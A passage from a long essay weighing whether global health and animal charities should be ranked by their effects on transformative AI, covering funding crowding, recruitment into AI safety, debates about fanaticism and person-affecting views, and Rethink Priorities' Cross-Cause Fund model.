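| 100 trillion | 800,000 | to 1/4,000 | $120 billion |
| 1 trillion | 8,000 | to 1/40 | $1.2 billion |
| 40 billion | 320 | to 5/8 | $48 million |
| 8 billion | 64 | none, as nets already lead | – |

EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the movement, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give. Even if all of that money went to AI, spending would not reach $120 billion. But if a trillion lives are at stake, roughly 1–3% of the new money going to AI would be enough to put bed nets ahead of AI work. Crowding therefore matters most to people whose estimates of the stakes fall in the middle of the range.

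If nets also improved the odds by 1 in a billion, as cause A does in the invented example, AI work would need to fall only to about an eighth of its value when the stakes are very large. On the same assumption, that happens at about $240 million a year. But part of the nets' effect may come from some of the people they save, or some of their donors, going into AI safety, and those people also achieve less as the field gets more crowded. Effects through calmer politics or kinder values don't have this problem.

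Extra donations to health charities can also do less good as funding grows. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, largely because it expects more giving in the future. If that money funds the cheapest ways to save lives, saving another life may cost more than $4,000.

Money for AI work may become plentiful before capable people do. EA Funds thinks the field will soon lack organisations that can use the money, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. If so, another capable founder may achieve much more than another large donation to an established AI institute. A project in another cause that happened to produce such founders could then rise in the ranking relative to one that only sent money.

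Most AI grants may achieve nothing. EA Funds expects this of its own grants and relies on an occasional big success to make up for the rest. A high failure rate doesn't by itself favour nets. If one grant in fifty succeeds, and does a hundred times as much good as the same money spent on nets, the fifty grants together do twice as much good as spending all the money on nets. It would be more serious if the whole field achieved nothing. In the comments under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic found it unclear whether the AI safety community had made much difference to government interest or to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Someone replied that interpretability tools can already identify some misalignment, while acknowledging that the researcher Neel Nanda doubts they will be a complete solution. This is reasonable evidence that the work can achieve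 its immediate aims, but weaker evidence that it improves the odds of a good transition, especially as some safety work may backfire.

A person's skills can also make up for a large difference between fields. Suppose a typical worker does 40 times as much good in AI safety as in a hen campaign. One campaigner is ten times as effective as her typical colleague, but would be only a tenth as effective as a typical AI safety worker. She would then do two and a half times as much good by staying as by switching. Few people are in her position, and Lewis found it suspicious how often people who took up effective altruism decided that their existing career was best for them. He was fairly confident that his own decision to stay in medicine didn't really follow from the merits. *Longtermists should work on AI* makes a simpler exception for personal reasons, since most people value things besides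 their impact and changing careers can require large sacrifices.

A foundation whose charter restricts it to global health can't fund AI research, however highly that research ranks, but it can still ask which health project would most improve how transformative AI turns out. Lewis would expect the answer to differ from the usual recommendation, because even within a cause, how well a project serves one goal is only weakly related to how well it serves another. He noticed that people who defended animal charities for their effect on the far future usually recommended the same projects as people who cared only about the animals. A donor restricted to animal welfare who took Hinchcliffe's argument seriously might fund efforts to change AI companies' guidelines before funding another cage-free campaign.

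### People and money that change causes

Other causes might affect AI most by attracting people who later move to working on it. One commenter described the usual path into effective altruism as starting with an intuitive cause, such as global health or animal welfare, and leading gradually to AI safety. One person who makes that move could easily do more to improve how AI turns out than the economic growth from a few hundred bed nets would.

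Anthropic is the strongest example of how much a change of interest can matter. According to another forum commenter, most of its co-founders and many of its early employees were deeply involved in effective altruism and the neighbouring rationalist community. The commenter thinks it at least plausible that this involvement led them to take AI seriously enough to start the company in 2021 or join it early. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the valuation the commenter used, that is about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever disbursed.

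The commenter tells this story to show that early interest in AI may end up helping the older causes. Many of these donors promised to give away part of their income before they focused on AI, and a substantial share of the money may go to global health and animals. Hinchcliffe's argument depends on an effect in the opposite direction. The pledges support it only to the extent that an interest in older causes brought people to AI and their work there made a good transition more likely. The founders might have become interested in AI anyway. The Rethink Priorities team also notes that people worried about AI's dangers did much to speed up its development by founding companies and raising money for them. Nobody knows what the pledged shares will be worth when the founders sell them.

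This route also favours outreach over direct aid. Another $4,000 of nets protects more children but probably doesn't bring anyone new into the movement. People join because of books, talks, careers advice and friends. To take invented figures, if outreach about global health costs $100 for each new donor, and one donor in 2,000 later takes up a career in AI safety, each such career costs $200,000. This effect is easier to check than almost any other indirect effect on AI. An organisation could measure the real figures by asking AI safety workers how they started, then compare the cost with that of an AI safety course.

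This route may be too slow, however. The movement became more interested in AI in the mid-2010s, and the prospect of enormous donations came about ten years later. Someone who joins through global health in 2026 and follows the same course would have similar sums to give in the mid-2030s, by which time Halstead forecasts that AI will probably have automated coding. Recruits who go straight into AI research or policy could help much sooner. But now that AI is in the news every day, more of them would presumably have found that work without coming through global health.

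People who care about malaria or hens can fairly complain that this treats their cause as a way to recruit people for AI work. It could also hurt recruitment, since newcomers join because the movement seems to take poverty and animal suffering seriously, and they may leave if they learn that it values those causes mainly as a way to interest them in AI. Recruitment through other causes probably works best when the people who run those causes aren't trying to recruit for AI.

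### What organisations decided

In the forum post *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its existing material online. Bowerman wrote that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), on 80,000 Hours' own website, gives the timeframe as "within the next decade" instead.

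Both versions justify the shift by the size of the risks and the "fairly limited amount of work" on reducing them. The second reason is a claim about diminishing returns, and it will weaken if tens of billions of dollars go to that work. It should remain stronger for 80,000 Hours than for a donor, because 80,000 Hours supplies people.

80,000 Hours' shift towards AI drew criticism even from readers who thought it might be right. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a newcomer to the movement, reports that about 80% of new podcasts and other content would concern AGI. The newcomer thought this might be justified but was wary of how little the organisation had consulted anyone. Others asked what would happen to its reputation if AI progress levelled off, and whether people who found AI risk abstract would still join the movement.

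A later essay accused 80,000 Hours of declaring the analysis finished, although comparing causes had been the organisation's main purpose. Koehler, speaking for herself, replied that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate outcome to aim at in order to do good. That seems right, since a malaria charity counts nets delivered rather than total human happiness. But the choice still needs checking from time to time, and an organisation that mostly studies AI may be slow to notice if another cause becomes more important. A staff member, writing in a personal capacity, argued in a memo that the organisation should keep teaching the movement's ideas, partly because this helps make AGI go well.

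MacAskill wanted to widen the work on AI while keeping the older causes. His own research, which he calls "AGI Preparedness", covers the governance of space, rights for AI systems, the values people should give those systems, and what a good society would look like after AGI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he complained that companies are trying to build AGI without any picture of how people would live alongside trillions of AI beings. He added that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue what that good society looks like".

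Diminishing returns support this proposal, because the first few people to work on a neglected question usually achieve more than the next few on a crowded one. The proposal also makes it harder to distinguish direct from indirect work. A philosopher who has spent years on the moral status of fish might be unusually well prepared to study the rights of AI systems. But that benefit would come from her expertise, and a donation to a fish charity wouldn't necessarily produce more such expertise.

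EA Funds has only partly adopted MacAskill's wider agenda. In 2026 it announced that it would close its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017, and replace it with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team and starts with about $1 million. It will mostly support new projects in technical safety and governance, typically with less than $150,000 each. It cites MacAskill's essay as one reason it will also consider subjects such as AI sentience, but it expects these to receive a small minority of its grants.

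For now, the new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. It says it sees fewer opportunities in those fields and has little expertise in them. These reasons don't imply that AI always comes first. EA Funds also still supports other causes. Its Animal Welfare Fund recently raised a lot of money under a full-time leader, and EA Funds hopes the AI fund will do the same.

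## Moral objections to the ranking

Someone could accept that transformative AI is coming soon, that it will determine much of the future, and that bed nets and hen welfare campaigns both affect how it turns out, and still refuse to rank causes by those effects. They might reject the argument's fourth premise, that we should go by expected value, or object to how the calculation treats people.

### Fanaticism

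In the invented example, with 100 trillion lives at stake, cause B ranks above cause A because it improves the odds of a good AI transition by 3 in a billion rather than 1 in a billion. But a donor who chooses B can be almost certain that 150 more people will die than if they had chosen A, and that AI will turn out the same either way, since choosing B adds only a 2-in-a-billion chance of changing the outcome.

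Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the claim that any chance of a large enough benefit, however tiny, is better than a modest benefit you could have for certain. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might allow minds to live on indefinitely. The chance that the donation makes the difference could be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but if it does, infinitely many happy lives follow. The research has the higher expected value, and still would if the nets saved a billion people.

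The payoff can be finite. An introduction to the subject, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares saving one person for certain with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. The second option saves ten people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one.

Many people think it obvious that the donor should save the one person. Wilkinson considers two further reasons to think so. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so any usable rule has to tolerate small errors, including treating a very small probability as zero. Bradley Monton points out that maximising expected value works well in the long run because gains and losses average out, but a person lives only once and won't make enough of these bets for one to pay off.

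Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. He replies to Smith that a rule about ignoring small probabilities must itself tolerate small errors, so it would also permit ignoring slightly larger probabilities, then still larger ones, until people could ignore everything. He thinks Monton's point is weaker about ethics than about self-interest, because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and if enough people take enough unlikely chances to do good, some will eventually succeed. He admits that this reply isn't decisive, since it is at least somewhat plausible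 that people should care how much good they themselves actually do.

The evidence about jurors and patients also counts against Hinchcliffe's ranking. If people can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, they are unlikely to be good at judging whether a hen campaign improves the odds by 1 in a billion or 3 in a billion.

### Every way out has a cost

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

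Each trade multiplied the prize by ten and cut its probability by only 0.1%. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles must do one of three things:

- A reckless theory accepts the whole series, and so gives up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous.
- A timid theory refuses at some point, and says that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability.
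- A non-transitive theory accepts that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

The simplest timid view is that value has an upper limit. How much good a donor can do then depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would hardly be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Wilkinson similarly objects that, on some of these views, a donor would need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity.

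Ignoring every outcome below some threshold of probability doesn't work either. Ten extra years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so the rule could ignore all ten years. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of what might happen, except to break ties, but they think the revised rule is still too timid.

Recklessness has its own problems, because a reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite benefit. A donor who accepts recklessness in order to rank nets and hens by their effect on AI might then have to give everything to positronium. They could reply that a good AI transition is the most likely route to any infinite payoff, but that is another guess about the far future. The arguments for fanaticism aren't conclusive either. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows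 that two of the principles behind them contradict each other when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The first is to prefer a gamble that is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The second is to ignore uncertainty about distant places that one can't affect.

Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible and aren't inclined to give up transitivity. A critic who calls Hinchcliffe's ranking fanatical therefore also needs a rule for choosing, and every known rule has implications that are hard to accept.

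### A small share or a long shot

A 1-in-a-billion effect can arise in two quite different situations. In the first, a donor contributes a small share to something that will probably matter. If a million donors each improve the odds by 1 in a billion, and their effects add up, together they improve them by 1 in 1,000. It would be odd for all of them to give nothing because each share is so small. In the second, the positronium case, the whole project is unlikely to succeed however many people donate, because donations can't change whether the universe has the right structure.

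Greaves and MacAskill think small donors to long-term causes are mostly in the first situation. Suppose spending $1 billion reduces the chance of an asteroid impact this century by 1 in 120,000. A $10,000 donation should then reduce it by about 1 in 12 billion. The good the donor could do with nets shrinks in proportion, so the comparison between the causes stays the same.

It is therefore fairer to apply the test for fanaticism to the whole effort. The Global Priorities Institute's example is spending $1 billion on AI alignment for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such probabilities may not be small enough for fanaticism to be a problem, and that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences anyway. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% rather than their cautious 0.1%, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000, which few people would call fanatical.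 Pooling donations makes the gamble look more reasonable, but it also makes the sacrifice much larger, since the same $1 billion would save about 250,000 people if spent on malaria nets.

Nets do worse on this test. At the rate invented for cause A, spending $1 billion on nets would improve the odds of a good AI outcome by 1 in 800,000, and even that assumes the effect is good. Hinchcliffe's comparison is therefore more open to the charge of fanaticism than ordinary AI safety work.

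A rule that ignores improbable outcomes wouldn't exclude cause A's effect on AI if a good transition is reasonably likely. Suppose A raises the chance of a good transition from 50% to 50.0000001%. To exclude that effect, the rule would have to ignore tiny *differences* in probability, and then it would also imply that each of the million donors should stay at home. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Petra Kosonen argues more generally that longtermism survives even if people discount small probabilities.

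Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes rather than funding nets, much as it leads people to buy insurance. This is right only if a bad AI transition is fairly unlikely. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and a bad one 25, and a risk-averse person values each at its square root, which gives 10 and 5. To a risk-neutral person, cutting the chance of the bad future by one percentage point is worth 0.75 of a unit of certain benefit. To the risk-averse person, it is worth about 0.96 of a unit if the bad future has a 5% chance, but only 0.67 if it has a 50% chance, because the certain benefit is then more likely to arrive in the bad future, where it counts for more. People who are very pessimistic about AI might therefore find that risk aversion favours nets.

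Monton's kind of caution concerns the donor's own contribution rather than the state of the world. A donor who can't bear the thought that their money achieved nothing will choose bed nets whatever the odds on AI.

### Whose interests count

The stakes reach 100 trillion lives only if people who don't exist yet count as much as people who do. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later are not worse off, because they never exist. On these views, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the loss of future generations does not make it worse.

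If only the 8 billion people alive today count, cause A moves back above cause B, in line with their direct benefits. Direct work on AI can still rank highly. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and it would kill everyone, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what money achieves implies that $800,000 spent on AI saves 3,200 people alive today, compared with 200 if spent on nets. Someone who cares only about the present generation might therefore have a strong reason to work on AI safety, but almost no reason to compare nets with hen campaigns by their effects on AI safety. If the risk is 0.1%, the cautious figure, nets still save more people.

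AI can also matter on a person-affecting view because of people who will be born later. Greaves and MacAskill point out that humanity survives in many bad AI scenarios, so a large population exists either way and the outcome changes how good its lives are. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would make 100 trillion future lives 10% worse. If ten such losses count as one life, the stakes are 10 trillion lives, and B is worth three times as much as A.

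Whether a person-affecting view counts the dictatorship as worse depends on how it handles identity. Almost any large change alters who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so the dictatorship's subjects would not be the people who would otherwise have lived in freedom. Under narrow person-affecting views, futures that contain different people can't be compared, so the dictatorship can't count as worse. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. Wide versions match the people in one future with the people in the other and compare how well their lives go, which makes the dictatorship much worse.

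On a wide view, preventing the dictatorship is worth 1,250 times as much as preventing an extinction that kills 8 billion people. A donor who holds such a view should favour projects that protect democracy or improve the values of AI systems over projects that only make extinction less likely, including extinction by an AI that leaves no conscious minds behind. Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that people who expect the future to be bad on balance have no reason to prolong civilisation, but do have a reason to improve one that will last anyway.

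Giving less weight to later welfare simply because it comes later would also reduce the stakes. A discount of 1% a year works like influence fading at the same rate. It reduces 100 trillion lives to about 10 billion, which puts A ahead again. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount defeats their argument. They reject such discounting, as nearly all moral philosophers do, but economists are more divided. In a survey they cite, 38% of economists who specialise in the question agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

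### Using people as means

Ranking causes by their later effects can also mean ranking the people they help. In his 2013 doctoral dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, Nick Beckstead wrote that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a rich country is about as important as saving one in a poor country. But he argued that saving a life in a rich country probably has larger ripple effects, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He had therefore come to find it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal.

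Beckstead wrote about ripple effects in general, but AI makes the consequences starker. Suppose a hospital has two sick children and can treat only one. The first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of growing up to work on AI safety, the second has a 1-in-a-million chance, and such a career improves the odds of a good transition by 1 in a billion. With 100 trillion lives at stake, saving the first child is worth 101 lives and saving the second is worth 1.1. By this reasoning, the hospital should treat the first child even if it could treat 90 children like the second for the same price. And if speeding up AI is dangerous, saving a child who is likely to design computer chips might have negative value. Hinchcliffe's list of the effects of global health work includes saving people who go on to make chips.

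If the calculation favors treating one sick child over another because she is more likely to become useful to AI researchers, most people would see that as a reason to reject it. A sick child has a claim to treatment because she will otherwise die, however useful she might later be. Passing her over for that reason treats her as a less useful tool. The calculation also adds to existing unfairness, because the favored child's better prospects probably come from having been born somewhere richer.

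A defender can answer that Beckstead compared lives *other things being equal*, and the costs of saving them aren't equal. Saving a life with nets costs about $4,000, and saving one in a rich country usually costs far more. This is a good practical answer, but it doesn't meet the objection, because the second child would keep her place only by being cheaper to save. With the numbers above, the hospital should still prefer the first child unless saving her costs more than about $370,000.

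A better reply is that usefulness to others isn't the same as worth. In an epidemic, most people would vaccinate nurses first without thinking that a nurse's life matters more than a shopkeeper's. But nurses go on to treat the people who had to wait, so anyone can see how the shopkeeper benefits. Nobody could show the second child's parents, with evidence they should accept, how treating the first child helps them.

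The strongest reply is that future people matter for their own sake too. If the first child would make a disaster less likely, ignoring that effect leaves out trillions of people only because nobody can meet them. A critic can answer that each of those people would gain only a minute improvement in their prospects, while the child in the hospital would lose her whole life. Wilkinson and his opponents disagree about a question very close to this one, whether trillions of minute improvements can outweigh one death.

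Donors might use this reasoning only to choose between causes, not to decide which patients a hospital treats. That would avoid the ugliest cases, since a donor who prefers one charity to another isn't turning away someone who has come for help. But donors who choose between causes still decide who gets help. *against longtermism* objects that people who act on Greaves and MacAskill's view would first stop donating to programmes for malaria, malnutrition, blindness and deworming. Hinchcliffe's argument needn't have this result, and he slightly favoured global health. But the same reasoning would have counted against saving children from malaria if he had guessed differently about chips.

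### Separate budgets

In 2014 Karnofsky wrote that he saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's claim that the number of possible future lives dwarfs everything else. He gave the claim some weight but didn't think it rational to let such a speculative argument dominate his decisions. By 2018 he was leading Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and had to turn this view into a way of dividing grant money.

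Karnofsky expected that estimating every grant's value on one scale and funding the best would put nearly all the money into a single "worldview", his term for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He was mainly deciding between three worldviews. One judges grants by the long-term future, another by how much they help people within a shorter period, and the third does the same as the second but gives animals substantial weight. He doubted that any scale could be fair to all three. Some people reject long-term calculations because they distrust speculative numbers, and answering them with an expected value made mostly of speculative numbers assumes what they dispute. Beckstead and Thomas find a related problem, which is that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility becomes reckless if they give *any* credence to a reckless theory.

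Karnofsky's solution was to divide the money into separate budgets, each with its own standard. He thought the long-term budgets would probably get at least half. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which at the time meant GiveWell's recommendations. These grants should help as many people as possible, as much as possible, according to reasoning that doesn't depend on exotic claims. Grantmakers could therefore compare malaria nets with other health programmes by the deaths they avert, without having to consider their effects on AI.

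Karnofsky illustrated the appeal of this with invented figures. Suppose cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, while good health charities improve one year of human life for $500. If a year of a chicken's life counts for 0.5% of a year of a person's, the campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar. Now suppose a rare-disease treatment would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. Per dollar, it would do 1,000 times as much good as the health charities, but less than half as much as the campaigns. If all causes were ranked on a single scale, the treatment would get no funding, but funding it seemed intuitively right to him.

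The obvious objection is that dividing money into separate budgets avoids comparing the causes. If a funder believes that a dollar does 2,500 times as much good in one budget as in another, it is hard to see why the second budget should get any money. Someone also has to decide how much each budget gets, which is itself a comparison between causes. Karnofsky partly conceded this, calling an even split "blunt and unprincipled" and saying that dividing the money would require many deep judgment calls.

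He hoped to improve on an even split by imagining the worldviews as people who bargain with one another. They might agree in advance that the long-term budgets would grow if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be unexpectedly high, and shrink if it turned out to be low. Under such a deal, alarming news about AI would move money from health to AI safety without changing which health charity is best. This seems a reasonable way to take AI seriously without judging malaria nets by their effect on it.

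However, separate budgets protect nets from Hinchcliffe's question less than they seem to. Karnofsky suggested that a near-term budget might count effects within about 50 years, and many forecasts put transformative AI inside that period. Alternatively, it might count future generations up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. At the lower limit, the stakes are 80 billion lives, and cause B is worth slightly more than cause A (290 versus 280). At the upper limit, B is worth more than twice as much as A. Only the straightforward-charity budget clearly excludes such effects, because it bans exotic claims.

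Some of Karnofsky's reasons for dividing the money apply mainly to large foundations. He wanted staff who could work in many fields, useful advice for other donors, and some results that would arrive soon enough to learn from. A person giving $4,000 a year needs none of this. But he also thought that giving a substantial amount to plain, well-supported ways of helping people guards against self-deception. A version of himself who knew less about AI, he thought, would distrust him if he gave nothing to such work. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a private donor who has calculated that the best thing about saving a child from malaria is its effect on AI.

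## How one funding model counts AI when it compares causes

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides pooled donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (pandemics, nuclear war and AI). It promised to compare malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and AI policy grants on a single scale (Rethink Priorities, 2026). To do that, it had to quantify how AI affects other causes. AI could make a health or animal charity's work more or less useful, which would change the charity's direct benefit (D in the earlier formula). Hinchcliffe asked about the reverse effect, of such a charity on AI.

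### Three reasons to expect less from other causes

In 2025 the Rethink Priorities team examined three arguments that AI leaves other causes with little to achieve. The optimistic one is that a superintelligent AI that does what people want will end malaria and factory farming without help from those causes. The team replied that even if this happened in five years, saving lives until then would still be worthwhile. Many problems also persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but political changes in the United States removed the money and infrastructure for delivering them. The team cites an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

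Factory farming may be even harder to leave to AI, because opponents of reform will have AI too. Meat companies can use it to make their farms more profitable, whereas no industry will use it to oppose work on malaria. An AI that follows most people's present preferences might also build more factory farms. The team therefore suggests asking what kinds of progress a project needs, whether AI is good at them and whether opponents will also use AI. By these standards, a donor could reasonably leave the search for a malaria drug to AI, but not a change in farming law.

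Pessimists argue that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The team pointed out that a nuclear war would also undo most charitable work, yet few people think everyone should work only on preventing one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, work on health and animals keeps about 90% of its expected value. But this reply is weaker if the chance is higher, and at 90% only about a tenth of the value would remain.

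According to the third argument, AI will change the world so much that charities should save their money and make new plans afterwards. The team answered that some knowledge will stay useful, such as what makes chickens suffer, and that a field that stops work loses its experienced people. It added that if AI might equally help or hinder a plan, the effects could cancel out. This seems its weakest reply, because the situation looks like one of Greaves's complex cases, in which unknown effects don't cancel out. Still, Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* suggests that risk-neutral donors consider saving a decent share of their money, because AI may bring high investment returns and new things to fund. It suggests that donors give more now if they worry about AI safety or doubt that transformative AI will arrive within a decade.

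### From arguments to numbers

These replies don't establish how much value other causes lose. The reader who suggested a loss of 50–90% argued that moving substantial resources to AI might be justified even if work on factory farming kept 30% of its value.

The Rethink Priorities team had resisted applying one figure to every cause, but the model it launched the following year initially used one. The model combined several worldviews, in roughly Karnofsky's sense, and each could include a probability of a near-term AI catastrophe. It cut the score of every fund that didn't work on AI risk by that percentage, which was 40% in the launch inputs. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said the figure was also meant to cover the chance that AI makes a charity's work pointless without killing anyone. To estimate it, he had informally asked several people, including some at AI labs, and added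 his own judgment.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the current version, which models extinction separately and gives each fund a multiplier for AI's other possible effects on the fund's work. A multiplier below 1 means AI makes the work less cost-effective, and one above 1 means AI makes it more cost-effective, for instance by speeding up research.

Applying the same 40% cut to every fund misses the differences between their multipliers. Suppose instead that extinction cuts every fund's expected benefit by 25%, and we then apply a separate multiplier to each. A health fund with a multiplier of 0.8 keeps 60% of its value, the same as under the 40% cut. A fund that wins cage-free pledges might have a multiplier of about 0.25, based on Vaintrob and West's rough allowance for AI, and would keep only 19%. A project that restricts the ingredients for biological weapons might have a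 multiplier of 2, which would make it worth 1.5 times as much as before.

Campaigns with different levels of risk can still have the same multiplier. If AI is equally likely to ruin a campaign or double its value, the multiplier is 1, the same as for a campaign that AI doesn't affect. Davis suspected that distinguishing a smaller effect from a smaller *chance* of any effect would change the results more than adjusting the 40%.

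### One fund, step by step

Donors can try their own assumptions in the Donor Compass, a quiz based on the model. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* calculates a score for GiveWell's grants, using data from March 2026 and an earlier version of the model. The calculation starts with many simulations of what a fund achieves, which give a distribution of results. For a risk-neutral donor, the model uses the average. It then multiplies the effect in each period by the weight the donor gives that period.

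| Period | Lives-saved effect | Weight | Counted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10–20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276.25 |
| 20–100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100–500 years | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 500 years | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The counted effects add up to about 12,892 (Rethink Priorities gives 12,895). The donor in this example gives years of human life a moral weight of 1, which leaves the figure unchanged. Adding the benefits of less disability and higher incomes brings GiveWell's total to about 20,024. The example sets the AI discount at zero. The 40% discount would reduce that total to about 12,000, and a 90% discount would reduce it to about 2,000.

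The current model replaces the weight for each period with two factors between 0 and 1. The wash-out factor accounts for effects that fade and for a future smaller than expected, and the other accounts for cluelessness. If a donor sets them to 0.5 and 0.2 for the period after 500 years, and the model multiplies them, the result is the 0.10 in the table. Setting the cluelessness factor to zero for everything after a century wouldn't affect GiveWell's score, but it would remove nearly all the value of a fund that tries to prevent extinction.

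### Why the AI discount changes so little

A reader of the launch announcement doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI was advancing so fast. Davis replied that raising the discount from 40% to 90% would not send much more money to AI. It would also reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons too. The scores in the Donor Compass example help explain why.

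| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score if sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (pandemics) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The risk-neutral scores for the first three funds are very large because they count future generations. The sceptical scores reduce the weight of the best 2.5% of simulated results, to 1% of full weight at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. Those few results contain most of the expected value of preventing extinction, so discounting them makes the scores negative. This doesn't mean that the most likely outcome is slightly harmful, as Rethink Priorities interprets it. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of gaining 1,000 units and a 2% chance of losing 100, and otherwise does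 nothing. Its average is 8. Without the best 1% of outcomes, the average is about −2, but the most likely outcome is still no effect.

For a donor who is sceptical in this way, the AI fund is worse than nothing, so no cut to GiveWell's score can make it the better choice. For a risk-neutral donor, the AI fund scores about a tenth as much as Sentinel Bio. Even a 90% cut to every other fund's score leaves Sentinel Bio slightly ahead, at 1.12 × 10³⁰ against 1.10 × 10³⁰. A cut that applies equally to health, animals and pandemics can't change the order among them. In this example, the AI fund's share depends far more on the donor's attitude to risk, and on how often AI work backfires in the simulations, than on how badly AI disrupts everything else.

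How a donor combines worldviews also matters. Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% confidence in the sceptical scores and 20% in the risk-neutral ones. One method, much like Karnofsky's separate budgets, divides the money in the same proportions, giving $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Another averages the scores, weighted by confidence, and gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, because 20% of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000. On these figures, Sentinel Bio would still get everything if the donor had only 5% confidence in the risk-neutral scores, but at 4% its negative sceptical score would outweigh its positive risk-neutral one and GiveWell would get everything.

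The Cross-Cause Fund averages the results of six methods, weighted by its confidence in each, rather than relying on either method alone. It used nine at launch. It allocates money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score each time that fund receives money, to account for diminishing returns.

### Where the money goes

The fund set its launch allocation on 18 May 2026, with 46% for animal welfare and about 18% for global health. The second figure is inferred from another reader's complaint that animals got two and a half times as much as people. That leaves about 36% for pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI together. Rethink Priorities explains the large share for animals by the number that can suffer, the low cost of helping each one and results that are easier to observe than an averted catastrophe. On the fund's home page, *Cross-Cause Fund*, it acknowledges that it is less confident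 in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds, because this depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each danger.

Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. At the launch percentages, that would be roughly $320,000 for animals, $130,000 for health and $250,000 for catastrophic risks.

However, the allocation assumes a budget of $200 million, nearly 300 times the $700,000 in the first round. In the Donor Compass example, a donor with one worldview and $10 million gives it all to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million, the same donor gives $40 million to the nuclear fund, because Sentinel Bio's best opportunities run out. Rethink Priorities defends the large assumed budget by arguing that each gift is part of a much bigger pool. This is reasonable if other donors to these funds follow a similar plan. If they don't, the first $700,000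 might do more good split among fewer funds.

### Disputes over the inputs and the team

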